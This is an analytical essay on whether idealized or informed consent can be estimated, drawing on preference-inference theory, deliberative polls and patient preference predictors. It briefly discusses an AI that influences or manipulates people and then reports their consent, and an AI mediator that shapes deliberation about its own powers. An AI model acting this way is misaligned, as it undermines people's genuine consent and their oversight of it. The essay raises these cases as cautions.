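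The rules that fit can even predict changes in opposite directions. If each gain is 5 points smaller than the last, the gains run 10, 5, 0, −5 and −10, and support is back at 40 percent in the fifth month. This rule fits the first three surveys as well as the other rules do, and its prediction for the third month, 55 percent, is within the margin of error of theirs.

Under the harmonic rule, support would exceed 100 percent after 227 months, or about 19 years, so the rule has to fail at some point. But it could fail at 62 percent support or at 95 percent, and two months of surveys don't show which.

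An explanation of why people change their minds would be a better reason to prefer one of the rules. Suppose that 20 percent of people refuse only because they mistakenly think nobody could switch the AI off, and that in each month of study half of those who still think so discover their mistake. Support then rises by 10, 5 and 2.5 points, as the halving rule predicts, and the total gain levels off at 20 points because nobody is left with the misunderstanding. Researchers could test this explanation by telling a new group about the switch on the first day. If support in that group jumped from 40 to 60 percent at once, there would be much more evidence for the forecast of 60 percent than a curve through three points.

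The forecast would still be about correcting one misunderstanding. Long reflection might also lead people to considerations that nobody in the study had thought of, and the experiment with the switch provides no evidence about those.

### How much a majority can afford to lose

Without a transfer assumption, final support could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent whatever the surveys find, because any number of people on either side might change their minds about the proposal. Recruiting more people makes the 55 percent estimate more precise but does not narrow this range.

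Assumptions narrow the range, and one can calculate how strong an assumption a given conclusion needs. If 55 percent accept, the majority survives only if the further net loss stays below 5 points. Only the net loss matters, so if 550 people out of 1,000 accept, 200 of them could change their minds and the majority would survive, provided that more than 150 of the others came to accept.

Support has been rising, which is some reason to expect that it won't fall by 5 points. But two months of study moved it by 15 points, and the assumption is that decades of further thought would not lower it by a third as much. Sampling error makes the assumption more demanding, because a result of 55 percent in a survey of 500 people is compatible with true support of about 50.6 percent, and a net loss of 0.6 points from there would end the majority. A rule requiring two thirds would need a net gain of nearly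 12 points from 55 percent, so its defenders would have to assume that support keeps growing.

Stating the bounds shows what each side has to defend, though it doesn't settle who is right. Given these surveys, someone who says a majority would accept on reflection is claiming that the net loss would stay below 5 points, while someone who says a majority would refuse must assume a larger loss and should be able to explain where it would come from.

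### Telling a mistake from an unusual wish

Extending a series of percentages doesn't take into account what people want. A more ambitious method infers people's wants from their behavior, then predicts what they would choose in other circumstances. If those wants stay the same when circumstances change, the method can use wants inferred in cases people can check to predict choices in cases they can't.

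*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and AI researchers use people's choices to infer what they want. In one example, economists studied Danes' choices about cars under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. They used the wants they inferred to predict the effects of tax rates with no close precedent in Denmark, and concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on gas would leave most citizens better off. In another example, researchers used 110 million trips from Google Maps to infer how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

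These cases are encouraging for the transfer assumption, although in both, people could check the predictions by changing the tax or driving the route. Rawat and Rust also warn that many different sets of wants usually fit the same behavior. Suppose that the only path to a café passes a bakery, and a man walks to the café every morning. He may come for the coffee or for the smell of bread, and an observer who guessed the wrong reason would still predict every walk correctly until the path closed just beyond the bakery. Then the man would keep coming if he liked the smell and stay home if he wanted coffee.

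Watching people in varied circumstances helps an observer infer what they want. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to identify the wants of someone who chooses rationally. They also point out that some predictions are the same for every set of wants that fits the behavior, so an observer can rely on those predictions without knowing which set is right.

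Idealized consent is a harder case because it is supposed to correct people's mistakes, so an observer has to tell a mistake from an unusual wish. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone can't do this. They describe a person with two components. A reward function, R, says how much the person values each action in each situation. A planner, p, is the reasoning, good or bad, that turns those values into behavior. If π is everything the person would do in every situation, then

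p(R) = π.

An observer sees only the person's behavior, π. The theorem is that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. The proof is very short, because one can always choose a planner that produces π whatever the person wants.

Suppose Nora refuses to be governed by an AI. She may want to govern herself and be reasoning well. She may want nothing at all and be refusing by reflex. Or she may want the AI to govern but always do the opposite of what would achieve her goals. All three explanations fit everything she has ever done. More observation wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation. By contrast, the wants of the man at the bakery become clear when the path closes.

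Choosing the simplest explanation does little to rule out the reflex and secret-longing explanations, even if both seem silly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the reflex explanation is very simple because it only has to describe the behavior. The secret-longing explanation needs a program hardly longer than the sensible explanation does, because it only adds two minus signs, one in front of the wants and one in front of the reasoning.

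They argue that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the reflex one, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. For example, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They offer this as a conjecture, and the lengths also depend on the programming language. But the minus signs alone show that simplicity can't distinguish Nora's wants from their exact opposites.

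The problem also arises with plausible explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand, which loses only if he holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet so that they compare cards. She may want money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may be trying to seduce him, want him to win big, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has them. She is reasonably sensible either way, but she wants to win the hand in the first case and lose it in the second.

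Looking inside her head could show whether she was calculating odds from the cards or studying Bob, but only if we knew which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob. An easier test would be to watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would usually work with a person, but they say that is because we already assume a great deal about how people think.

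They call such premises normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People share many of these beliefs, such as that people seldom aim at the opposite of what they want. Hoang suggests another, that what people say when asked is a better guide to their considered wishes than what they do. On that assumption, if a man watches cat videos but says he wishes he preferred mathematics videos, his considered wish is for the mathematics videos.

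The theorem is compatible with our knowing that Fred wants the diamond. It shows that part of this knowledge comes from assumptions that no amount of watching him could supply, and nobody disputes those assumptions in Fred's case.

In Nora's case they are likely to be the main point in dispute. Suppose she refuses largely because she distrusts sudden change. One team of forecasters treats this distrust as a bias that reflection would remove, and another treats it as one of her values. The teams could agree about everything she will ever do and still give opposite answers about her idealized consent, so a record of accurate predictions would not favor either team. People's judgments about what is rational are also not very stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which psychologists argued for one answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some participants changed their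 minds about which answer was rational.

Even when researchers agree on how people reason, several reward functions may still produce the same behavior. This ambiguity is usually called *partial identifiability*. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) examines it using a more realistic model than the standard one of how people weigh the near future against the distant future.

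Watching people learn could provide some evidence about idealized consent, which is partly about learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines what an observer can infer about a learner whose choices become, on average, nearly as good as the best ones available. In general, the observer can infer only which action the learner prefers in each situation. The observer might learn that Nora likes self-government best, but not by how much, or how she ranks the alternatives she never chooses. A forecaster would need to know both to predict how she would respond to a new offer. Stronger assumptions about the learner allow more to be inferred, but the paper concedes that one of the usual ones doesn't respect the limits of human reasoning.

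A similar ambiguity arises when an AI has influenced the people whose consent it reports. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss an AI that changes how somebody behaves, by anything from manipulative advertising to brain surgery. Her behavior afterward could mean either that she wants something new and is pursuing it sensibly, or that she wants the same things as before and the AI has overridden those wants. If an AI had taught the 500 people in the study, the rise from 40 to 55 percent would not show whether they had learned something or had given in.

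### Paying people to find out what they want

Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, give people a reason to overcome their ignorance instead of correcting for it. In their example, a company about to launch a new AI model, GPT-5, wants to forecast long-term demand. Consumers don't know how much value they would get from the product, and finding out takes effort, such as a week of testing. The company wants to learn the values they would report after making that effort. It can recruit as many people as it likes and pay them any amount.

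In a standard method, people state the most they would pay for a product, and then somebody draws a price at random. Anyone who offered at least that price gets the product and pays the price drawn. A high offer risks overpaying and a low one risks missing a bargain, so people do best by answering honestly, though their answers may still be uninformed.

Suppose the product is worth $1 to half of the population and nothing to the rest, so its average value is 50 cents. Everybody sees the same free demonstration. It is equally likely to be accurate, pleasing only the people who would value the product, or slick, pleasing everyone, and viewers can't tell which. Someone who liked it should conclude that the product has a two-thirds chance of suiting them, and offer 67 cents. Someone who didn't like it should offer nothing. The average offer is therefore 67 cents if the demonstration was slick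 and about 33 cents if it was accurate. Both are wrong, and the company could have guessed the correct 50 cents from the odds without asking anybody. Surveying more people wouldn't help.

Camara and colleagues add a step in which people first predict the average offer and earn a bonus for accuracy. The bonus follows a scoring rule that, like the Brier score, rewards people for stating their true beliefs. The company wants people to study their own values, and the bonus encourages this if people's values are related, because learning your own value then helps you predict what others will say. With a large enough bonus, people keep investigating as long as their errors have a common source, such as the slick demonstration. The remaining errors are nearly unrelated and cancel out in the average.

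With a very large sample and very large bonuses, this method can recover the population's average informed value. It doesn't always, because each person's incentive to learn their own value depends on what everyone else does. If the others learn, their offers reflect their real values, and learning your own value helps you predict those offers. But if nobody learns and everyone makes the same uninformed offer, the average offer is easy to predict, and there may be no reason to find out more. Even then, the estimate is at least as good as the best guess available before anyone learned anything.

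There is no such guarantee for the share of people who would buy at a particular price. Camara and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an estimate of that share at least as good as the best uninformed guess under every stable pattern of behavior people might fall into. Claims about consent are often of this kind, because "60 percent would accept" means that a proposal is worth more than nothing to 60 percent of people. The average value of a proposal doesn't determine that share. If each of 100 people gains 1, the average gain is 1 and all of them would accept. If 40 people gain 10 and the other 60 lose 5, the average gain is also 1, but 60 would refuse.

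They also adapt the method to choosing between two policies. When people settle into the pattern in which learning is worthwhile, the method selects the policy with the greater total value. If everyone's gains and losses are the same size, the method can be close to an ordinary majority vote in which voters first bet on the margin. But in the example with 40 winners and 60 losers, it would adopt a policy that most people would refuse even when fully informed. Economists would call that outcome efficient, but it would be a poor basis for claiming consent.

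All of these results assume that each person can learn her own value at some finite cost, which can be enormous because the planner can pay any amount. Camara and colleagues describe this as a strong assumption. They explain that each person has to be the "authority" on her own value, meaning that nobody else has relevant information that she can't get.

That is reasonable for a week of testing a chatbot, but much less so for long reflection on government by an AI. No payment would let Nora finish fifty years of thinking before a vote next spring. If the AI understands things about her interests that she never could, she is not the authority on those interests. The premise also assumes that she has one value to discover, and that it stays the same however she looks for it.

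The paper therefore supports estimates of fully informed consent where people could get the information themselves. Its method still needs testing on real people, with limited samples and budgets. Market research would be a good place to start, because consumers eventually get to know a product and their later purchases would show whether the forecast was right.

### Claims that an observation could refute

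Some claims about idealized consent could be tested in a similar way. Claims about a kind of reflection that people can actually undertake are the easiest to refute. For example, the claim "At least half of the citizens would accept after two months with these materials" is false if a large random sample spends two months with the materials and only 35 percent accept.

Claims about people's reasons are also testable. If a government says that people refuse only because they think nobody could switch the AI off, researchers can show them the switch and ask again. Continued refusal would refute the explanation. A forecast of 60 percent support based on that explanation could still be right by luck, but there would be little reason to believe it.

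The claim that further study never lowers support is false if support falls from 55 to 40 percent in the third month, far more than sampling error would explain. The fall would remove one reason for thinking the majority was secure, though support could still recover.

A single case can refute a claim about every reflection path. Suppose the claim is that Nora would accept however she reflected. If she completes one admissible path and refuses, the claim is false, but if she accepts, the other paths remain untested. Her refusal counts only if the people making the claim have said beforehand which paths are admissible and when each one ends.

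By itself, the claim that 80 percent of people would accept after ideal reflection cannot be tested this way, because it is compatible with 55 percent support after two months and with 30 percent after ten years. An AI that made this claim could also publish forecasts for the early stages, such as 71 percent after a year, and a result of 60 percent would then be evidence against its method. A result of 71 percent would be evidence against the halving rule, but not against a rule on which support peaks at 71 percent and then declines.

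## What real people choose after learning and deliberating

In a deliberative poll, researchers bring together several hundred randomly chosen citizens for a weekend to learn about an issue and discuss it. This falls far short of giving a whole country fifty years to reflect, but it is probably the closest anyone has come to observing what an informed public would agree to. Other researchers use ordinary survey data to calculate what respondents would think if they all knew as much as the best-informed among them. If the two methods gave the same answers, that would be some reason to trust the calculation where nobody can run the poll.

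### A weekend in Dallas

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a deliberative poll called America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters from around the United States to Dallas in September 2019. The research organization NORC recruited the voters as a random sample. Before seeing any materials, they rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor), as in an ordinary poll. They then received a booklet with the strongest arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee and experts with opposing views had checked the booklet for balance.

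From Thursday to Sunday, the voters alternated between small groups and full assemblies in 90-minute sessions. The organizers randomly assigned people to groups of about 13, each with a moderator trained not to reveal personal views. The groups discussed the arguments and agreed on questions, which they put to panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Nobody had to vote in public or reach a joint decision. Before going home, all but three of the 526 participants privately completed the same questionnaire again.

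A control group of 844 other voters answered both questionnaires without getting the booklet or joining the discussions. Their answers hardly changed, so that month's news probably doesn't explain the changes among the voters who deliberated.

Fishkin and colleagues focus on 26 proposals that sharply divided the parties. These are the average ratings for seven of them:

| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after |
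|---|---|---|
| Fund a savings bond for every newborn | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying for legal status | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.9 → 5.3 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.2 → 6.2 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 |
| Repeal the estate tax | 3.3 → 3.3 | 5.7 → 5.4 |
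| Tax capital gains like wages | 6.4 → 6.5 | 4.6 → 4.6 |

Democratic support for the bond fell from 62 to 21 percent, although a Democratic presidential candidate had made it a centerpiece of his campaign. Republican support for first sending undocumented immigrants home fell from 79 to 40 percent. On the trade agreement, Republican support rose from 23 to 62 percent and Democratic support from 66 to 88 percent.

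Average ratings of the two tax proposals at the bottom of the table barely changed, but individual opinions can change a good deal while the average stays steady. Republicans who had given repeal of the estate tax a 10 rated it 6.9 on average after the weekend. They made up at least 15 percent of Republicans, so their change alone would have lowered the party's average by nearly half a point. The average fell by only about a quarter of a point, so other Republicans must have become more supportive of repeal.

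Some movement away from the extremes would have happened anyway, because a person who starts at 10 can only stay there or come down. But even compared with control group members who also started at 0 or 10, participants from the two extremes moved significantly closer together on all 26 proposals.

The parties moved closer on some issues but did not agree on all of them. They ended the weekend about as far apart on the Green New Deal as they had started. On the minimum wage, 59 percent of Democrats were still in favor and 71 percent of Republicans were against. These results refute the claim that people will agree on such questions once they have had balanced information and a civil conversation, but not the claim that they would agree eventually.

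### Ten months later

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports another survey of both groups in July 2020. It combines each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a single score from most liberal to most conservative. The participants' scores had moved much of the way back toward where they were before Dallas, and the remaining change seemed to disappear when compared with the control group.

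Fishkin and colleagues argue that the poll is still useful advice to a government despite this, because a government should want to know what people think while the arguments are fresh. Afterward, memories fade and people go back to their usual friends and news. That is a fair reply if people changed back because they forgot the arguments. But they had also lived through a pandemic and most of a presidential campaign by then, and some may have changed back because they had learned something. The scores don't show which explanation is right, so someone who wants to know what these voters would think on reflection has no obvious reason to choose their opinions in September over their opinions in July, or the reverse.

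Some changes lasted better in a later poll about election rules. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up covers more than 500 people who deliberated online and answered again about three months later. Support for letting people with felony convictions vote after prison rose from 50 to 65 percent, then slipped to 58. Opposition to letting party representatives challenge voters at polling places rose from 49 to 72 percent, then fell to 59. Support for auditing a random sample of ballots rose from 57 to 64 percent and stayed there. The lab selected shifts in opinion that were still significant after three months, so a typical shift probably fades more than these did.

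In October 2020, the 2019 participants also preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 in the control group. No one would have expected this difference from their policy scores. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made people more politically engaged. By July, for instance, participants were more likely than before to know which party controlled each house of Congress, a topic the deliberations had not covered.

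Another possible explanation is that people who will spend a weekend discussing politics in Dallas already differ from people who will only fill in a questionnaire. To test this, Fishkin and colleagues predicted participants' votes from their backgrounds and their opinions before the weekend, including their opinions of Trump and Biden. The predictions were about right for most participants but underestimated Biden's vote among those with middling policy views. Differences in the measured opinions therefore don't seem to explain the gap, though an unmeasured difference could.

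### Deliberating about AI, and with its help

In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a deliberative poll about AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks for their users. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favored using agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as having the user approve an action before the agent completed it.

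This makes their consent conditional on keeping a veto. Reporting only that people accept AI agents in medicine after deliberating would omit that condition, and an AI that governed without asking for approval couldn't claim their support. Participants also favored agents that adapt to local culture. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that they wanted agents to do this by asking users directly rather than inferring their preferences from their location or language. This is weak evidence about politics because it concerns product settings, but these participants, after deliberating, did prefer being asked to having their wishes estimated.

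The lab had run another poll a month earlier, about Colorado's rules for algorithms that help make decisions in areas such as hiring, housing and health care. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that the national sample had 202 participants and 273 controls, and the Colorado sample had 52 participants and 67 controls. A sample of 52 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so even if 57 percent of the Colorado participants supported a rule at the end, a majority of the state might still oppose it after the same deliberation.

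AI can also take part in the deliberation. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator that read participants' opinions, drafted a statement for the group, and revised it in response to their criticisms. Participants endorsed its statements more strongly than statements by a human mediator. The groups were also less divided afterward, which did not happen when people only shared their opinions with one another.

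The endorsements are actual consent, but only to a statement. A mediator that looks for wording everybody can endorse may find something vague, such as "AI should be used carefully", which people can support while disagreeing about every particular use. Division fell in Tessler and colleagues' groups, which suggests that people agreed on more than wording. But the fall doesn't show whether they found better reasons or drifted toward whatever the mediator wrote, and that difference would matter a great deal if the statement were about the mediator's own powers.

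### Setting everyone's knowledge to the maximum

A deliberative poll requires bringing people together and giving them time to talk. The statistical alternative requires only a survey of people's opinions, backgrounds and knowledge. Suppose a town of 1,000 people is considering letting an AI settle disputes between landlords and tenants, and everyone takes a quiz about how the AI works.

| Group | People | Support |
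|---|---|---|
| Renters with low scores | 500 | 60% |
| Renters with high scores | 100 | 40% |
| Homeowners with low scores | 200 | 50% |
| Homeowners with high scores | 200 | 70% |

Overall, 58 percent of the town supports the proposal. Among the 300 people with high scores, support is 60 percent, which might suggest that knowledge makes people slightly more favorable. But two thirds of the high scorers are homeowners, compared with 40 percent of the town. The statistical method assumes instead that each low scorer, if informed, would answer like the high scorers in the same group. Renters are 60 percent of the town and homeowners 40 percent, so

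informed support = (0.6 × 40%) + (0.4 × 70%) = 52%.

Researchers do the same with more traits by fitting a statistical model to the survey and then setting everyone's knowledge to the top of the scale.

In *Uninformed Votes*, Bartels (1996) estimated how people would have voted in the six US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 if they had been fully informed. He tested whether voters who know little use shortcuts, such as a candidate's party, to vote as they would if fully informed, and whether any mistakes they make cancel out across millions of people. An individual's probability of voting for a candidate differed from the fully informed estimate by about ten percentage points on average. Many of these differences did cancel out, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, enough to change the result of a close election.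 Democratic candidates did almost two points better.

Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied a similar method to policy questions from national surveys in 1988 and 1992. He concluded that surveys often misrepresent what the public would say if everyone were equally well informed, because people know little on average and some social groups know much more than others. On some issues the public looks more progressive than it would if well informed, and on others more conservative.

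"Fully informed" means much less here than it does in philosophy. Althaus's *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* quotes the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who defines people's interests as what they would prefer with perfect information, including what they would learn by living out the consequences of each choice. The statistical method can only estimate what people would prefer if they knew as much as the best-informed people in a survey, who haven't lived out every choice either.

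### Whether the calculation matches what informed people do

The obvious way to test such a model is to inform people and see what they do. In *A more informed electorate would benefit the Democratic Party*, Fowler and Margolis (2014) found that learning where the parties stand on the issues raises support for the Democrats by as much as 15 percent, because people with progressive views are less likely to know the parties' positions.

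Bartels's estimate, by contrast, implies that Democrats would have done slightly worse with fully informed voters. Both results could be right. Fowler and Margolis's information shows people which party shares their policy views without changing those views, much as opening the boxes showed Fred where the diamond was. Bartels's model also allows for everything else that well-informed people know, and it uses elections from decades earlier. But anyone who had used his model to predict the effect of telling people the parties' positions would have got the direction wrong.

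The Dallas participants' votes fit Bartels's other finding somewhat better, because Trump was the incumbent and Bartels estimated that incumbents lose support when voters are better informed. But the 2020 gap in Biden's lead was 24 points, or roughly 12 points of the vote, much larger than the 5 points Bartels would have predicted. The comparison is also weak because it rests on one unusual president.

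The agreement with Althaus's results is better on economic policy. *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ*, by Caplan, quotes the political scientist Robert Erikson, who is unconvinced by those results. Erikson points out that Althaus's informed public is more favorable to free markets and less favorable to government services, yet also more favorable to taxation. That combination might suggest a flaw in the model, but real people in Dallas moved toward a similar one after learning more. They shifted to the right on economic questions overall, and Democrats became less keen on free college tuition and much less keen on the bond. Meanwhile, both parties turned against cutting the corporate tax rate, and the average Republican rating of that proposal fell from 5.8 to 3.5. Democrats had raised the national debt as a reason to doubt expensive programs, and concern about debt is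 also a reason to oppose tax cuts. The match isn't complete, because Democrats also became less supportive of a wealth tax.

Fishkin and colleagues cite experiments that separated the parts of a deliberative poll. People who only received the information changed their opinions little or not at all, so something about discussing it seems to be necessary for opinions to change much. A model that estimates informed opinion by adjusting knowledge alone won't capture this effect unless the knowledgeable people it was fitted to learned by arguing with people who disagreed with them.

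So the calculation sometimes agrees with observation about the direction of a change, but it isn't reliable enough to replace asking people.

### Nineteen minutes for each proposal

If each of the five topics in Dallas had one small-group session and one assembly, participants spent 15 hours on 47 proposals, or about 19 minutes on each. That is far more time than most voters spend, but closer to an ordinary poll than to fifty years of growing up. Participants learned facts and heard arguments, but nobody tried to improve their general reasoning or their knowledge of their own motives, so the results bear mainly on fully informed consent and hardly at all on idealized consent.

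The polls are still useful for finding opinions that depend heavily on what people know. Democratic support for the bond fell from 62 to 21 percent in four days. We shouldn't treat either figure as a settled wish, since more time might have moved people again. Opinion about the estate tax held steady, but this is weaker evidence of a settled view than it looks, because people may have held firm for good reasons or may not yet have heard the argument that would change their minds. Using any of these figures to predict the result of long reflection requires a transfer assumption. An AI's forecasts would still have to get the polls' early results right, such as the fall in support for the bond.

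### The booklet, the volunteers and the people at home

Whoever writes the briefing has some control over the result. On all five of the polarized immigration proposals, opinion in Dallas became more sympathetic to immigrants, and a skeptic might suspect that the booklet was slanted. Opinion on the economy moved to the right, which partly answers this concern, because a slanted booklet would have had to change sides between topics. Expert checks also help, but they mostly concern which facts and arguments to include. Jabarian and Sartori (2023), in *Critical Thinking via Storytelling*, gave 706 Americans the same information about whether companies should pay users for their data, presented in the style of tweets, a Facebook post or a newspaper article. The Facebook version was most effective at making people notice that they had reasons on both sides. Two fair booklets with identical facts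 could therefore lead different numbers of people to reconsider. Organizers could test this by having people on opposing sides write rival booklets and assigning participants to them at random.

The choice of questions matters at least as much. Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, collaborated on the poll about AI agents. Outside organizations vetted the briefing, which is a safeguard against slanted facts. But the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where agents are most valuable, and both presuppose that people will use them. A balanced briefing doesn't help participants who would have preferred to consider a different question.

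The people who agree to take part may also be unusual. In 2019, participants and controls gave nearly the same answers before the weekend about whether people who strongly disagree with them have good reasons or think clearly. They also did about equally well on five of seven general political knowledge questions. These similarities make it less likely that the Dallas weekend attracted only open-minded, well-informed people, but they can't rule out every difference between people who accept such an invitation and people who decline.

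Because information alone seems to change so little, group pressure is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Participants spent the weekend with the same dozen or so people and came to like their opponents more. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' ratings of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' ratings of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. Private questionnaires remove the pressure to vote with the group, but they don't stop people from changing their minds because they like somebody. But a wish to please one another doesn't explain the results well. Most Republicans did not support the trade agreement at the start, so Democrats who wanted to please them should have become less enthusiastic about it, but they became more enthusiastic.

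The statistical method avoids group pressure but has a problem similar to the one with volunteers. People who know a lot about politics also tend to be richer and better educated, so setting everyone's knowledge to the maximum can amount to giving everyone the opinions of the well-off. Comparing renters with other renters removes part of this distortion, but some remains if, for example, the renters with high scores are mostly law students who expect to own homes soon. Their 40 percent support would then partly reflect their prospects, and a retired renter who learned the same facts might answer differently. Adding more traits to the model helps only if the survey measured them. Informing a randomly chosen group avoids this problem because chance decides who learns the facts.

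The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that even after a perfect deliberative poll, if the participants change their minds, many people who did not take part will disagree with the result and won't feel that it represents them. In *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, Fishkin and colleagues answer that the result represents what the whole public would think under good conditions, since the participants are a random sample of it. That claim is reasonable and much better supported than most of its kind, but for everyone who did not take part, it is still a claim of hypothetical consent. A government that wanted their actual consent could publish the participants' reasons and then hold a vote.

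## Predicting patients' choices and asking them afterwards

Funer and Hempeler (2026) report in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital can't make their own decisions when an important one comes up. Somebody else, usually a relative, then has to decide, and is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. Medicine has therefore long acted on hypothetical consent, and researchers can check it in two ways. They can compare relatives' predictions with what patients say while they are well, and they can ask patients who recover whether they approve of what the doctors did.

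### How often relatives guess right

Doctors and lawyers call this standard substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates it into the question of what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances if she had been able to decide, and the moral claim that the right decision is the one that matches the answer. Even a relative who answers the question perfectly needs the moral claim to justify acting on that answer.

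The imagined patient differs only a little from the real one. She is awake, knows what has happened to her, and thinks as well as she used to. Her husband doesn't have to work out what she would believe after fifty years of study.

He may still get it wrong. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 studies that tested such predictions. Patients read about situations in which they could no longer decide for themselves, such as a coma lasting months after a major stroke. They said whether they would want particular treatments, such as a breathing machine, or cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. A relative or other likely decision-maker separately predicted their answers, and a prediction counted as correct if it matched the patient's answer.

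The studies covered 2,595 pairs of people and 19,526 predictions, 68 percent of which were correct. More than 90 percent of the scenarios concerned treatment needed to save or sustain life. Relatives did no better when the patient had picked them for the role, or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes. Those discussions may not have helped because they were too vague. For example, a wife who says she never wants to be "a vegetable" hasn't told her husband whether she would accept a breathing machine for a week.

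*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that relatives are no more reliable than chance. If chance means a coin toss, their 68 percent accuracy is clearly better. But if 70 of every 100 patients wanted a treatment, someone who knew nothing about them and always predicted "yes" would be right 70 percent of the time. An accuracy rate therefore doesn't show how much relatives know about a particular patient unless we also know how patients' answers were split.

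These studies also test predictions about people who are well and imagining a coma. Shalowitz and colleagues' *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) acknowledges that there is no way to find out what patients want while they are incapacitated. Applying the 68 percent figure to patients in a coma therefore assumes that predictions are equally accurate for them. A patient's earlier answer may also be out of date, so a husband who remembers his wife's answer perfectly could still be wrong about what she would say now. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which roughly 30 percent of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care.

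### Replacing the relative's guess with a model

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical model called a patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey a large population about which treatments they would want in imagined situations, and record each person's age, religion, education and other characteristics. When a patient arrived unconscious, the model would use the answers of people like her to estimate how likely she was to want a treatment.

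Critics objected that this treats the patient as a member of a group. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) bases the objection on autonomy, because the patient's own values should guide the decision and race or social class is a poor substitute for them. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) by proposing a version called the P4. This would be a large language model trained further on material by or about the patient, such as her emails, blog posts and medical records. Doctors or relatives could then ask the model what she would probably want.

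How much either predictor would matter depends on how much authority people give its output. Rid and Wendler suggested that a prediction could be an aid to discussion, a default that relatives could overrule, or a stronger default that they could overrule only for a compelling reason. Others have proposed letting an algorithm decide for patients who have no legal representative.

Starke and colleagues (2025) reported the first test of a predictor built with machine learning in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*. They used data on 1,811 people from the Swiss part of a long-running survey of older Europeans, and tried to predict whether each would want CPR. One model used demographic facts, another used information that medical records would probably contain, and the third also used details of the person's preferences. The researchers repeatedly trained each model on four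 fifths of the people and tested it on the rest. All three models predicted more accurately than the people's partners did, and the highest average accuracy was 70.6 percent.

That is encouraging, but the best model may be only slightly more accurate than a rule that predicts everyone wants CPR. In *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023) analyzed one round of the same Swiss survey and found that 65.2 percent of older adults wanted CPR. If the share was similar among the people in the test, the rule would have been right about 65 percent of the time, and the best model would have beaten it by about five points. Partners who did worse than the model may even have done worse than the rule.

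Language models have reached a similar figure on an easier kind of test. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (2026) used the answers of real people with a history of cancer to generate 50 synthetic patients. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, effects on health and cost. In the first experiments, GPT-4 saw 28 of a patient's choices and predicted the other 20, with a reported accuracy of 70.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. GPT-4 was already an old model by then, so newer ones might do better. But the synthetic patients exist only as data, so the test can't show whether a model would predict a real woman's choice from her emails.

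It also isn't clear how personal such predictions are. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues point out in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that accuracy of around 70 percent came from data in which patients wanted similar things. A model can do well on such data by learning what the average patient wants. Testing on that data is least informative about patients with unusual preferences, for whom the P4 would be most useful.

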